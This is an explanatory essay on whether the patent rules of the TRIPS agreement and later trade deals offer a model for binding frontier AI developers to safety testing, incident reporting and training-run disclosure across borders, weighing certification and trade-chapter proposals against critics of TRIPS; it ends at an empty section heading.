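# Whether patent rules in trade agreements are a model for binding AI developers to safety and disclosure duties across borders

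## How patent protection became a condition of trade

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) sets minimum rules for patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets that every country must accept to belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Governments concluded it in 1994, after eight years of trade talks. Until then, each state had largely decided for itself what inventors could patent and for how long. Since then, a state that refuses patents on new medicines has risked losing trade benefits on its textiles or fruit. Making trade benefits depend on how a state behaves in another field of policy is usually called trade linkage.

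Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. A small number of companies in a few countries, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and people all over the world use those models and bear their risks. A government that wants the developers to test their models, or to report what goes wrong with them, has direct authority only within its own territory. States might therefore try to write safety and disclosure duties into trade agreements, as they once did with patent protection, so that every country that hosts a developer has to impose them. Whether that could work depends partly on how the patent rules operate. TRIPS binds companies only indirectly, by requiring states to pass laws that companies must follow.

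### What a patent is and where it stops

A patent is a temporary right to exclude others from using an invention. The applicant must convince an examiner that the invention is new, inventive and useful (Shadlen, Sampat and Kapczynski, *Patents, Trade, and Medicines*, 2020). If the patent is granted, only its owner may make or sell the invention in that country until twenty years after the application. The prospect of high prices during those years is the reward for the research, but those prices also keep some people from using the result.

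A patent applies only in the country that grants it. A company with an American patent on a molecule but no Indian patent cannot stop an Indian firm from making that molecule in India, or from selling it in any other country where the company holds no patent. This matters more for medicines than for most products, because a new drug needs years of costly trials, while a rival chemist can copy the finished molecule quite cheaply. India used this limit to build a drug industry. Its 1970 patent law removed nearly all protection for pharmaceuticals, and the government pressed foreign drug companies to manufacture in India, starting from the basic ingredients.

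None of this broke international law. The main patent treaty of the time, the Paris Convention of 1883, centrally required countries to treat foreign inventors the same as domestic ones, so a country that granted its own inventors no patents on medicines could also refuse them to foreigners. More than 50 countries granted no such patents when the TRIPS talks began, according to Carlos Correa, who then headed the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators. His account appears in the *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Many rich countries had also refused drug patents until recently. In 1970, Britain, France and West Germany were the only European countries that allowed them. Japan began allowing them in 1976, and Spain and Norway in the early 1990s.

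The convention set no minimum term either. Patents lasted ten years in the Andean countries, seven in India in some cases, and only one year in another country. *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* (Abbott, 2025) identifies the gaps that troubled industry most as those in protection for medicines, agricultural chemicals, and the confidential test data that companies give regulators to get a product approved. A government that thought another had broken the convention could go to the International Court of Justice, but a judgment there carried no trade penalty.

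### From WIPO to the trade talks

In the 1970s and early 1980s, developing countries sought to loosen the rules of the Paris Convention, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, administers. Among other things, they wanted wider use of compulsory licences, which are government permissions to make a patented product without the owner's consent. Developed countries blocked the revision. Watal (2025), one of India's negotiators, surmises in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* that the episode frightened developed countries, because each country has one vote at WIPO, and led them to move the subject to a trade forum. The timing fits this guess about their motive.

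The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade forum that preceded the WTO, had very little to do with patents. In 1978 the United States proposed a GATT code against counterfeit trademarked goods, but only the European Communities supported it. Canada and Japan also backed a revised draft in 1982, but it still did not win general agreement.

American companies wanted much more than a customs code. They told their government that foreign copying contributed to the trade deficit, and that cheap copies could shut an original product out of a foreign market much as a tariff does. Pfizer and IBM led one of the coalitions making this argument. Correa considers it false for at least memory chips, where Japanese firms had gained ground by improving the manufacturing equipment. Congress still accepted the argument, and a 1984 law made weak protection of intellectual property abroad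 a ground for sanctions under Section 301, the statute under which the United States penalises trade practices it judges unfair.

GATT appealed to these companies because it allowed a state to retaliate against another that broke its commitments, whereas American lawyers complained that the WIPO treaties "lacked teeth". Many developing countries depended on exports of farm goods and raw materials, and Abbott recounts that industry expected them to think harder about copying medicines if doing so put those exports at risk. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati objected that patent rules did not belong in a system for freeing trade, but the companies prevailed.

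Ministers opened the Uruguay Round, the talks that produced the WTO, at Punta del Este in September 1986. Their mandate on intellectual property was vague. It covered counterfeit goods but also included a wish to "elaborate as appropriate new rules and disciplines". For more than two years, most developing countries maintained that they had agreed to discuss only counterfeits. Meanwhile, in 1988, industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan drafted a legal text that was, by Watal's account, very close to the eventual treaty.

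Despite that resemblance, the companies did not dictate every article. Adrian Otten, the GATT official who served as secretary to the negotiating group, describes the drafting in *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, eds., 2015). The rich countries tried and failed to agree on a common draft, so negotiators in 1990 faced five competing texts, and about 25 substantive issues remained open at the end of that year. India outmanoeuvred the United States on compulsory licences. The United States wanted to allow them only on very narrow grounds, while India proposed a single article, covering both compulsory licences and government use, that set conditions on how a state grants them but did not limit the grounds. Europe, Canada and Japan supported India's approach, which left the United States alone among the largest traders.

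### What developing countries got for it

The bargain took shape at a ministerial meeting in Montreal in December 1988. Correa, who was in the room, recalls developed countries saying they would make no concessions on agriculture and textiles unless intellectual property was part of the deal. Otten describes the same exchange more diplomatically. Latin American farm exporters then broke off the meeting because they thought the agricultural offer was too small, and developing countries did not accept talks on the full range of patent standards until April 1989. The two subjects remained linked. When the agricultural talks collapsed again in Brussels in December 1990, Argentina's minister burst into the TRIPS negotiators' room to stop them from working.

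A near-final draft came out in December 1991. Only two substantive changes followed, one of which narrowed compulsory licences on semiconductor technology.

In return, developing countries got trade rules for agriculture, which earlier rounds had mostly left out, limits on emergency import barriers, and long transition periods. They also got an end to the quotas on their textile and clothing exports by 2005, the year their last big patent obligations fell due. Otten writes that this timing was deliberate. Developing countries also hoped for relief from American sanctions. The United States had already retaliated against Brazil for refusing to patent medicines, and a treaty with its own procedure for disputes seemed likely to end such measures. They got less relief than they expected. The United States has put India on its annual list of countries with weak protection every year since 1989.

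A government that declined to join the WTO would also have lost the trade rights it already had, because the WTO agreement replaced the old GATT with a new one. Otten thinks this mattered a great deal, and observes that governments will usually use more political capital to avoid a loss than to win a new benefit.

Correa calls the outcome coercion. Otten puts more weight on the mood of the time, when communist governments were falling, many poorer countries were opening their economies, and stronger patents seemed a way to attract foreign investment. Both men took part, in different roles, and their accounts reflect this. But they agree that governments which saw little gain in patenting medicines accepted the obligation because it came with other things they wanted or could not risk losing.

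### How the agreement works

The WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (last amended in 2017) puts this bargain into practice in five steps.

1. The treaty sets minimum standards. Article 27 requires members to offer patents "in all fields of technology", with a short list of permitted exclusions such as surgical methods. Article 28 defines what an owner can forbid: making, using, selling or importing the product. Article 33 sets a term of at least twenty years from filing. Members may give more protection, but not less.

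2. Each member enacts the standards in its own law and chooses its own method. Developing countries had until 2000 for most of this, and until 2005 to introduce patents for products they had not covered before. The poorest countries have longer still. A state that used the extra years for medicines had to accept applications from 1995 onwards and keep them in a "mailbox" for later examination. The treaty also leaves important words undefined. It never says what counts as an "inventive step", and India has used that freedom to refuse patents on minor variants of known drugs.

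3. Private owners enforce their rights in national courts. Articles 41 to 50 require members to give judges the power to order an infringer to stop, to award damages, to make the other side produce evidence, and to act quickly before evidence disappears. No state has to set up special courts. Nor does any state have to send inspectors to look for infringement, since the owner has every reason to look for it.

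4. Members notify their laws to the TRIPS Council, a committee of all of them that monitors compliance and in which they can question one another. Abbott cites WTO figures of 125 notifications in 2024, of which 116 concerned laws and regulations. The Council thus receives information about statutes. It learns little about what particular companies do.

5. One state can bring a case against another. The two governments consult, a panel rules, and if the losing state does not comply the winner may withdraw trade benefits from it, if necessary in an unrelated sector. This is retaliation, and it now rests on a system that has had no working appeal tribunal since December 2019.

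If a Brazilian firm copies a medicine on which a Swiss company holds a Brazilian patent, the company sues in Brazil under Brazilian law, and the WTO is not involved. If Brazilian law offered no patents on medicines, the company would have nothing to sue under. It could not bring a WTO case itself, so it would have to persuade the Swiss government to bring one against the Brazilian government. The WTO would not order the firm that copied the medicine to do anything. If Brazil lost and left its law unchanged, Switzerland could raise barriers against Brazilian goods, in the hope that the exporters harmed, who had copied nothing, would press their government to change the law.

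### The clauses that go further

The governments that had demanded TRIPS considered it a good start but wanted more. The United States and the European Union then negotiated bilateral and regional trade agreements with TRIPS-plus provisions, which require more protection than TRIPS does. El Said (2010), in *Public health related TRIPS-plus provisions in bilateral trade agreements*, a guide for the World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean region, lists Bahrain, Jordan, Morocco and Oman among the countries that signed such agreements with the United States. Their health ministries, which would have to deal with the effects, took almost no part in the talks. Shadlen and colleagues compared the texts of 13 American agreements, with 19 partner countries, on five clauses that can affect the price of medicines.

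Term extension lengthens a patent to make up for delays at the patent office or the medicines regulator. Fourteen of the 19 partners accepted it. Correa (2017) points out in *Mitigating the Regulatory Constraints Imposed by Intellectual Property Rules under Free Trade Agreements* that the American agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic requires it for slow approval of medicines but not of farm chemicals. In the United States, such an extension kept the cancer drug Gleevec under patent until January 2015 instead of May 2013.

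The first maker of a drug submits clinical trial results to get it approved. Data exclusivity bars the regulator, for a fixed number of years, from relying on those results to approve a generic copy. TRIPS forbids "unfair commercial use" of such data but sets no period, and many lawyers think it allows a regulator to rely on them. All 19 partners accepted some form of exclusivity. If a drug has no patent in Guatemala, for example, a generic company there must still repeat the trials or wait for the exclusivity to end.

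Patent linkage makes the medicines regulator take account of patents. TRIPS does not require this, but seventeen partners accepted it. In the mildest version, the regulator tells the patent owner that a generic company has applied for approval. More often, it must also refuse approval while the patent lasts, even if a court might have found the patent invalid. Correa argues that some of these clauses are stricter than American law, under which the owner must go to court to block approval.

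Limits on compulsory licences are rarer. TRIPS lets each state decide on what grounds to grant one, but Australia, Jordan and Singapore accepted a narrower set of grounds. A government bound by such a clause might no longer be able to grant a licence because a price is very high.

Wider patentability provisions oblige a state to grant patents that TRIPS allows it to refuse, chiefly on new uses of old drugs. If a company finds that its blood-pressure pill also treats hair loss, it can seek another patent on that use, which will expire later than the patent on the pill. Australia, Bahrain, Morocco, Oman and South Korea agreed to grant such patents.

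These bilateral promises also benefit nationals of other countries. Under Article 4 of TRIPS, a member that gives one country's nationals an advantage in intellectual property must give the same advantage to the nationals of all other members. When Morocco lengthens patent terms to satisfy the United States, companies from Switzerland and Japan can claim the longer terms too.

### Three duties for AI developers

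A fair comparison requires AI duties as definite as a twenty-year patent term. Three examples cover much of what governments might ask of developers, and some states already have laws on parts of them.

- (a) Publication and incident reporting. A frontier developer publishes a safety framework, a document that states which severe harms it tests its models for and which results would make it delay, restrict or better secure a model. It also reports serious incidents to a regulator within a fixed time. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be one such incident.

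- (b) Outside testing before release. The developer gives an evaluator from outside the company enough access to test a new model for dangerous abilities, and does not release the model until the test is complete. The duty in this form demands a test and says nothing about a pass mark.

- (c) Notification of large training runs. The developer tells a regulator about any training run that uses more than a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for instance, the duty would cover a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶.

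Duties (a) and (c) are disclosure duties, and (b) is a safety duty. The following application of the TRIPS design to these duties is an inference. A treaty article would require each member to impose them on every frontier developer in its territory but let the member choose the statute and regulator. The member would notify a council of its law, and other states could bring a case if the law were missing or the regulator never applied it. These provisions would not be very difficult to draft.

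Private enforcement is harder to reproduce for AI safety and disclosure duties. A patent owner watches the market and pays for lawyers because it loses sales to each infringement. When an AI developer conceals an incident or skips a test, there may be nobody who both knows about it and has the right to sue. A regulator with its own staff and investigative powers would have to find and pursue violations, unless legislators gave customers, competitors or injured people the right to sue.

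The companies' incentives also differ. TRIPS contains one disclosure rule that reaches private firms. Under Article 29, a patent applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and companies comply because they receive a patent in exchange. None of the three AI duties comes with such a reward, so a state that wants willing compliance would have to offer something else, most obviously permission to sell in its market.

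## The view that market access can bind AI developers

Advocates of trade linkage would let a developer sell in a market only if its home country supervises it well enough. They argue that strict duties in one country do not stop a foreign attacker from using a model that no regulator has examined, and may cause that country's developers to lose ground to rivals in laxer countries. Governments that fear this may all regulate too little. But developers everywhere want customers in the biggest markets, so the governments of those markets could insist on proper supervision in a developer's home country.

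*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version of this idea. Most of its twelve authors came from universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. They left out military AI because they expected agreement on it to take longer.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under their plan, states would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to develop minimum standards and certify the countries that meet them. To get a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into its law and show that its regulators could reliably enforce them.

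The paper sketches what the standards might require. A developer would need a licence to train any model above a compute threshold, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. It would have to tell the regulator beforehand about the training method, the data and the hardware, and either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The company would also need its own licence, for which it would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules before. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence as well, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. These rules cover much of duties (b) and (c) in the earlier examples, and go further because a regulator can refuse a licence. The threshold is one-hundredth of the one in the example of duty (c), but regulators would be expected to adjust it as algorithms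 improved.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) instead recommends certifying individual AI systems, so that a system that passes gets easier access to foreign markets and its maker avoids repeating the same checks in each country. A careful developer could then earn a certificate even if its own government had no AI law. Under the IAIO plan, that developer would lose foreign customers along with the careless developers in its country, and would presumably press its government to pass the law.

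Some countries could not afford a technical regulator, so the IAIO would monitor companies for any state that asked, while the state kept the power to punish them. Trager and colleagues expect this to cost less than building an agency and to be more convincing to other governments. They quote Hans Blix, who as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency compared its inspections to those of a lift company, which people would trust more than a sign saying that the owner of the house had inspected the lift.

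### How the trade bans would work

Certified states would then admit an AI product only if its supply chain ran entirely through certified countries. For example, if a Dutch company built hospital software on a model from an uncertified country, it could not sell that software in certified states, even if the Netherlands were certified. The paper concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the legal tools would have to develop further.

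Certified states could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified ones. A certificate would not guarantee supply, since governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. The proposal follows the example of the groups of states that jointly control exports of missile technology and of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Members of such groups tell each other about sensitive sales and follow a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining an international regime.

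Governments have already tried controls on finished models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, a US directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. A ban on exports to uncertified countries might be easier to apply, because a company can usually determine a user's location more easily than their nationality. But the episode suggests that cutting off a service can hurt many people the government did not mean to exclude.

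The hardest part is getting states to impose such bans, because they face a collective-action problem. Suppose Brazil loses its certificate while German firms depend on Brazilian AI services. A ban would cost Germany money, but every certified state would gain from the pressure on Brazil, so Germany would prefer to leave the ban to others. If every government reasoned this way, none would act, even though all would be better off if they acted together.

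Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification. Germany would have to write them into law to keep its certificate. If Brazil then lost its certificate, the German ban would apply without any new decision. To spare Brazil, Germany would have to either persuade the other members to change the rules or give up its own certificate and its access to their markets. The burden of organising would therefore shift to governments that want to avoid enforcement.

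The authors say that this reverses the usual problem only "to some extent", and they name two drawbacks. Governments would need more political will to start such a strict agreement than a looser one that only asked them to adopt bans. And if a very large market left, each remaining member would have to choose between trading with it and staying certified. Some might leave too, which would make the certificate less valuable to the rest and could lead more members to leave. The design also seems to shift part of the problem to the IAIO, which would have to withdraw the certificate of any powerful member that failed to apply the bans.

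Under the plan, a small group of countries could start and let others join later. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* applies similar trade measures to a more drastic aim, a worldwide halt to work on AI far more capable than people. Its proposed coalition could start without the United States or China, once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would refuse AI services from outsiders and restrict exports of AI hardware and software to them. If an outsider's research crossed agreed limits, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. The paper acknowledges that even isolation might fail if used late, because a superpower that thought it was close to total victory might accept enormous losses for a time.

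### The precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues argue that their plan is feasible because three international bodies already work similarly. They also cite a study that found international treaties with trade or financial penalties were the most likely to achieve their aims.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. National regulators can ground aircraft, but ICAO cannot. If the American regulator finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's, and the European Union has a similar law. Countries can also help each other improve their supervision. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan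 in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

According to the paper, civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Flying clearly became much safer, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to ICAO, since aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years. The paper itself attributes much of the direct effect on safety to national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together.

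The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in much the same way. It can't enforce its findings, but other countries' ports can turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short. Ships that call at a non-compliant state's ports may also face inspections and delays elsewhere, which gives shipping companies a reason to avoid those ports. The paper gives no figures for the IMO's effect on safety, but it says that requiring states to put enforcement into their own law has worked well in some parts of maritime regulation. This makes shipping the closest precedent for the paper's strictest proposal.

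The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 group of rich countries, issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It places countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list. Its assessors examine both a country's laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes, a method the authors would use for AI. By their account, 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering and the FATF's effect are both hard to measure. The figures are therefore better evidence that outside pressure can change national rules than that it reduces crime.

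The authors also point out that the most powerful states share an interest in safe air travel and in keeping nuclear weapons from others, but their interests in AI regulation partly conflict. One way to keep them involved would be to reserve seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

### AI chapters in free trade agreements

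In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, the lawyers Kushe and Mugdha (2025) propose starting with trade agreements between pairs of countries. They consider a global AI treaty "improbable, if not impossible", because the United States, the European Union and China approach regulation so differently, and they think the WTO lacks both the capacity and the political support to fill the gap. Two governments can agree on an AI chapter without waiting for others. If it works, other agreements can copy it, and a wider treaty might eventually follow.

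Their chapter would begin with definitions of terms such as "high-risk AI system" and "training data". A definition of a powerful AI model may be out of date before the treaty enters into force, so the definitions would sit in an annex that a joint committee could amend, and the parties would review them on a fixed schedule. Patent rules have less need of such updates, because a term of twenty years means the same today as it did in 1994.

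A standing Committee on AI and Digital Trust would update the technical annexes, interpret the chapter, carry out joint audits where necessary and ensure compliance. Each party would have to notify the other of safety incidents and serious model failures that might cross the border. This resembles duty (a), except that the reports pass between governments. Each government would therefore first need a law requiring developers to report to it. The chapter would also require transparency about high-risk systems, including cross-border access to their audit logs, the records of what a system has done.

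Most AI clauses in existing trade agreements only commit governments to try. In *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, trade specialists at the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific, call these clauses limited in scope and enforceability. Kushe and Mugdha would still allow the phrase "shall endeavor" at first, but only with a timetable for turning it into a binding duty. For example, a country might commit to trying to report incidents for three years and be obliged to report them from the fourth. TRIPS also gave poorer countries extra time, but the final obligation was binding from the start. Kushe and Mugdha do not say what would happen to a country that missed its deadline.

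Kushe and Mugdha's proposal offers technology as much as market access in return. Countries with young AI industries would get anonymised data and testing tools from more advanced partners and, as far as possible, predictable access to computing power. A country planning new export controls on chips would have to warn its partners in advance, except in urgent matters of national security. Kushe and Mugdha treat chips mainly as a benefit to secure for the partners, whereas the IAIO plan would withhold them from states that do not comply.

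Chapters of this kind could also spread unevenly. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, examined agreements with rules that affect AI and found that a small group of countries writes the templates that most others accept. The rules on moving data across borders, which mainly help companies trade, are often binding, while those on opening up government data are weak. TRIPS-plus provisions spread in a similar way, as the United States wrote related patent clauses into one agreement after another.

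### What the proposals share with TRIPS

Most of these authors started from areas other than patents. Trager and colleagues drew on the regulation of aviation, shipping and money laundering, and their appendix on trade law lists TRIPS among several treaties with a security exception. Kushe and Mugdha started from the digital chapters of recent trade agreements and do not discuss TRIPS.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) refers to TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, but not as a way to bind developers. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the expert group behind the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had also co-written the IAIO proposal. A footnote summarises the agreement, but the recommendations use only its technology transfer provisions, as a precedent for sharing computing power,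 algorithms and data with developing countries. The group mainly draws on the WTO for its procedure for settling disputes.

The same document warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". It argues that the risks of AI spread further and are harder to delimit because AI systems can act autonomously, change over time and enter many fields. It calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of any new system. It also criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques" of countries, which conflicts with the IAIO's chip restrictions and, to some degree, with any plan that begins with bilateral agreements.

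The comparison in the table is therefore an inference from the texts.

| Step in TRIPS | IAIO plan of Trager and colleagues | Trade chapter of Kushe and Mugdha |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty sets minimum standards | Kept, but the IAIO regularly revises them | Kept in part: a committee can amend the definitions and technical annexes |
| Each state enacts them in its own law | Kept; the law may also have to include the trade bans | Kept, but some duties become binding only later |
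| Private owners sue in national courts | Replaced by licences and regulators; lawsuits over harm play a supporting role | Replaced by audits and access to records |
| States notify their laws to a council | Replaced by certification of both the laws and their enforcement | Extended to incidents, with a standing committee |
| A state brings a case and may retaliate if it wins | Replaced by loss of the certificate, which closes AI trade with all certified states | Left open, apart from the committee's role in compliance |

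Both proposals give up private lawsuits, the part of TRIPS that costs governments least, as the main means of enforcement. In exchange, other countries would learn more about what happens in practice than the TRIPS Council does.

The penalties also differ. Under TRIPS, only the state that won the case can retaliate, and it can target unrelated goods such as fruit. Under the strict form of the IAIO plan, every certified state would have to impose an import ban, and the ban would apply to AI, so it would hurt developers whose government failed to supervise them rather than farmers. A country that sells no AI would lose little from the import ban, although it could still lose its supply of chips and models. However, as more manufacturers use AI to design ordinary products, a rule about supply chains could cover a large part of a country's exports.

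### The risk of leaking industrial secrets

An organisation that checks on AI developers might leak their secrets to competitors or rival governments, through its staff or through hacking. Trager and colleagues note that some states are thought to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear know-how, and they think countries with weaker AI industries might try the same.

Their main reply is that the national regulator would inspect the leading developers, so the IAIO would not need to. The regulator would act as a "firewall" between the company and the international staff, and the IAIO would examine the country's laws and how well its regulator worked. This protects secrets better than direct international inspection, but the IAIO must rely on what the regulator is willing to show it.

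Setting standards could still require sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, many tests don't require it. An evaluator can check whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack without knowing how the company trained it. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had already run related tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Compute thresholds are more difficult. If a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold based on older methods will miss that model, but warning the IAIO could alert competitors to the discovery. Regulators could estimate such gains without seeing the algorithm by comparing the computing power used to train each model with its test results. While only one company has the method, it might be enough for that company's government to know.

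For information that the IAIO did need, the paper cites the IAEA's handling of intelligence reports as an example. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider material from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few people, made staff sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. Governments could also brief the director general in private. A country with an advanced AI industry could brief the IAIO in the same way, or it could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, though other states might then find the recommendation less persuasive. The country could also assess foreign countries itself, as the American aviation regulator does.

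Kushe and Mugdha would keep the source-code clauses in existing trade agreements, which bar governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of market access. They would clarify that these clauses still allow a government to ask about the security, resilience and energy use of AI infrastructure. A regulator could then learn how well a company protects its data centre without receiving the code that runs there. Trager and colleagues doubt that such arrangements can settle every case, and expect the leading AI states to withhold some information even where sharing it would serve the public.

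## The view that patent clauses are a warning

Some of the people who know TRIPS best, including Jagdish Bhagwati, Carlos Correa and the political scientist Susan Sell, think it was a mistake that nobody should repeat. Between them, they argue that the industries that stood to gain wrote the rules, that weaker states accepted them under pressure, and that each agreement became the floor for a stricter one. Their underlying complaint is that patients in poor countries paid more for medicines so that foreign companies could earn more.

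### Rules written by the industries that gained

The Intellectual Property Committee, twelve chief executives from American companies such as Pfizer, Merck, IBM and General Motors, helped write the 1988 industry draft. *Private Power, Public Law* (Sell, 2003) attributes the committee's success to its economic power, its expertise in a technical subject and the concrete proposal it brought to governments. The committee also persuaded Washington that patents were part of free trade, although American courts had treated them as monopolies for much of the twentieth century.

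But Sell also warns that the story of twelve powerful men is incomplete. Pfizer helped lead a campaign for rules on foreign investment in the same round of talks, and the result disappointed the companies. On patents, it helped them that technology had become the rich countries' main strength in trade. They also had a government that could pressure other countries, and Sell remarks that their efforts would have made little difference if they had come from Burma. India's success in reshaping the article on compulsory licences supports this more qualified account. The companies put patents on the agenda and set the general level of protection, but they did not control every article.

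Businesses kept their influence over later trade agreements. *Intellectual Property in the Trans-Pacific Partnership* (Correa, 2017), a South Centre paper, describes the committee that advises American trade negotiators on intellectual property. Its members come from companies, business associations and coalitions that favour stronger rights. Correa thinks the negotiators left patients' interests off the agenda.

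### Pressure on weaker states

In the late 1980s, before TRIPS existed, the American drug manufacturers' association began pressing Chile, which granted no patents on medicines, to change its law and give 25 years of protection. The association rejected the law the government proposed in 1990 as inadequate. The government then drafted another with a term of 15 years, and the association said it was satisfied. Sell uses the episode as an example of a private group shaping a foreign state's legislation.

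The Corner House's *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* says more bluntly that American trade power crushed the resistance of developing countries. Those countries did get something in return, above all the end of the quotas on their textiles, but Panagariya argues in *TRIPs and the WTO* that the exchange was still uneven. Ending the quotas benefited both sides, because consumers in rich countries got cheaper clothes, whereas the patent rules benefited only rich countries and left developing countries worse off.

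*Have Developing Countries Gained From the Marriage* (2011) tests the same bargain with economic theory and trade data. It accepts that common patent rules can make the world as a whole better off, provided developing countries receive a lump sum to cover the higher royalties they pay. It finds that the end of the textile quotas did not compensate them for those royalties.

Even so, poorer countries might not have done better without TRIPS. Picciotto (2002), in *Defending the Public Interest in TRIPS and the WTO*, shares many of the critics' objections but argues that the alternatives could be worse. Without a common treaty, a country like Chile would face American sanctions and bilateral demands alone. TRIPS should be compared with the pressure that strong states would have used anyway, which the Chilean case suggests was considerable.

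### Each agreement as the floor for the next

Because TRIPS sets only a minimum, a government that wants stricter patent rules can seek them in other agreements. Correa writes that developing countries resisted further demands at the WTO after 2001, and that a proposed patent treaty at WIPO collapsed even though its supporters had cut it down to a few elements. Developed countries then turned to bilateral and regional agreements, where each partner country had less bargaining power and the promise of market access made patent clauses easier to accept.

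The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States negotiated with eleven other countries, went further than earlier agreements in some respects, and was the first trade agreement to extend data exclusivity to biological medicines, which manufacturers make from living cells. Yet it included Vietnam, where income per person was about one forty-third of the American level. The United States withdrew in 2017, and the other countries went ahead after suspending many of the patent clauses. American negotiators had also accepted lower standards for medicines in their agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama, after a 2007 deal between Republicans and Democrats. Minimum standards usually rose from one agreement to the next, but domestic politics could prevent this.

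The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) shows how a whole agreement could fail. The United States, the European Union, Japan and eight other countries negotiated it between 2008 and 2010, outside both the WTO and WIPO. It would have strengthened enforcement through courts, customs and criminal penalties, without creating new kinds of patent or copyright. The governments kept the drafts secret for most of the talks. *ACTA as a New Kind of International IP Lawmaking* cites reports of outrage among members of the European Parliament, whom the negotiators had not consulted before finishing.

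By early 2012 the agreement had drawn large street protests in Europe, mainly from people who feared it would lead to internet surveillance. The European Parliament, whose consent the Union needed, rejected it in July by 478 votes to 39. The agreement required six ratifications, and only Japan ratified it. Secrecy seems to have contributed much to the defeat, because opponents formed their views from leaked drafts and governments had few allies outside industry when the vote came. The same article summarises an earlier study by Sell, which concluded that when opponents defeat one such initiative, others replace it.

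### Why a free trader objects

Bhagwati, a prominent defender of free trade, criticises TRIPS on free-trade grounds. Lower tariffs normally benefit both countries, since buyers pay less and each country concentrates on what it does well. But a patent clause mainly transfers money from buyers in one country to patent owners in another. Bhagwati holds that a treaty for freeing trade is the wrong place to collect such rents, the economists' term for income from a legal monopoly. Panagariya reports that Bhagwati compares the WTO to a tripod with TRIPS as its short third leg, and that labour and environmental standards would add more short legs until it became a slow centipede.

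Suppose an existing drug costs $2 a pack to make. If it sells at cost, a country buys 8 million packs, and each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by a million packs.

- If several companies compete, the price settles at $2. The buyers would have paid up to $10 for some packs, and their total gain over what they actually pay is $32 million.
- If one company holds a patent, it earns most by charging $6 and selling 4 million packs. Its profit is $16 million, and the buyers' gain falls to $8 million.
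- The remaining $8 million goes to nobody. It is the value of the packs that people would have bought for more than they cost to make.

If the owner is foreign, the importing country's gain drops from $32 million to $8 million. The world loses only $8 million, because the owner's profit offsets part of the country's loss. The extra profit also encourages research, which has to be weighed against the world's loss. Panagariya expects little extra research when the countries that lengthen their patents are small markets, because companies already earn most of their money in rich countries. A larger market, or one with diseases that rich countries rarely see, might encourage more, although Panagariya had seen no concrete evidence of how large that benefit was.

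Bhagwati (2002), in *Afterword*, complains that people tend to merge several separate questions. Two of them are whether patent protection helps poor countries and whether it makes the world economy more efficient. Even if it does both, governments must still decide whether to enforce it with trade sanctions. If sanctions are acceptable, governments could put them in a separate treaty instead of in the WTO, as they have done in some environmental agreements.

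### Forecast prices and measured prices

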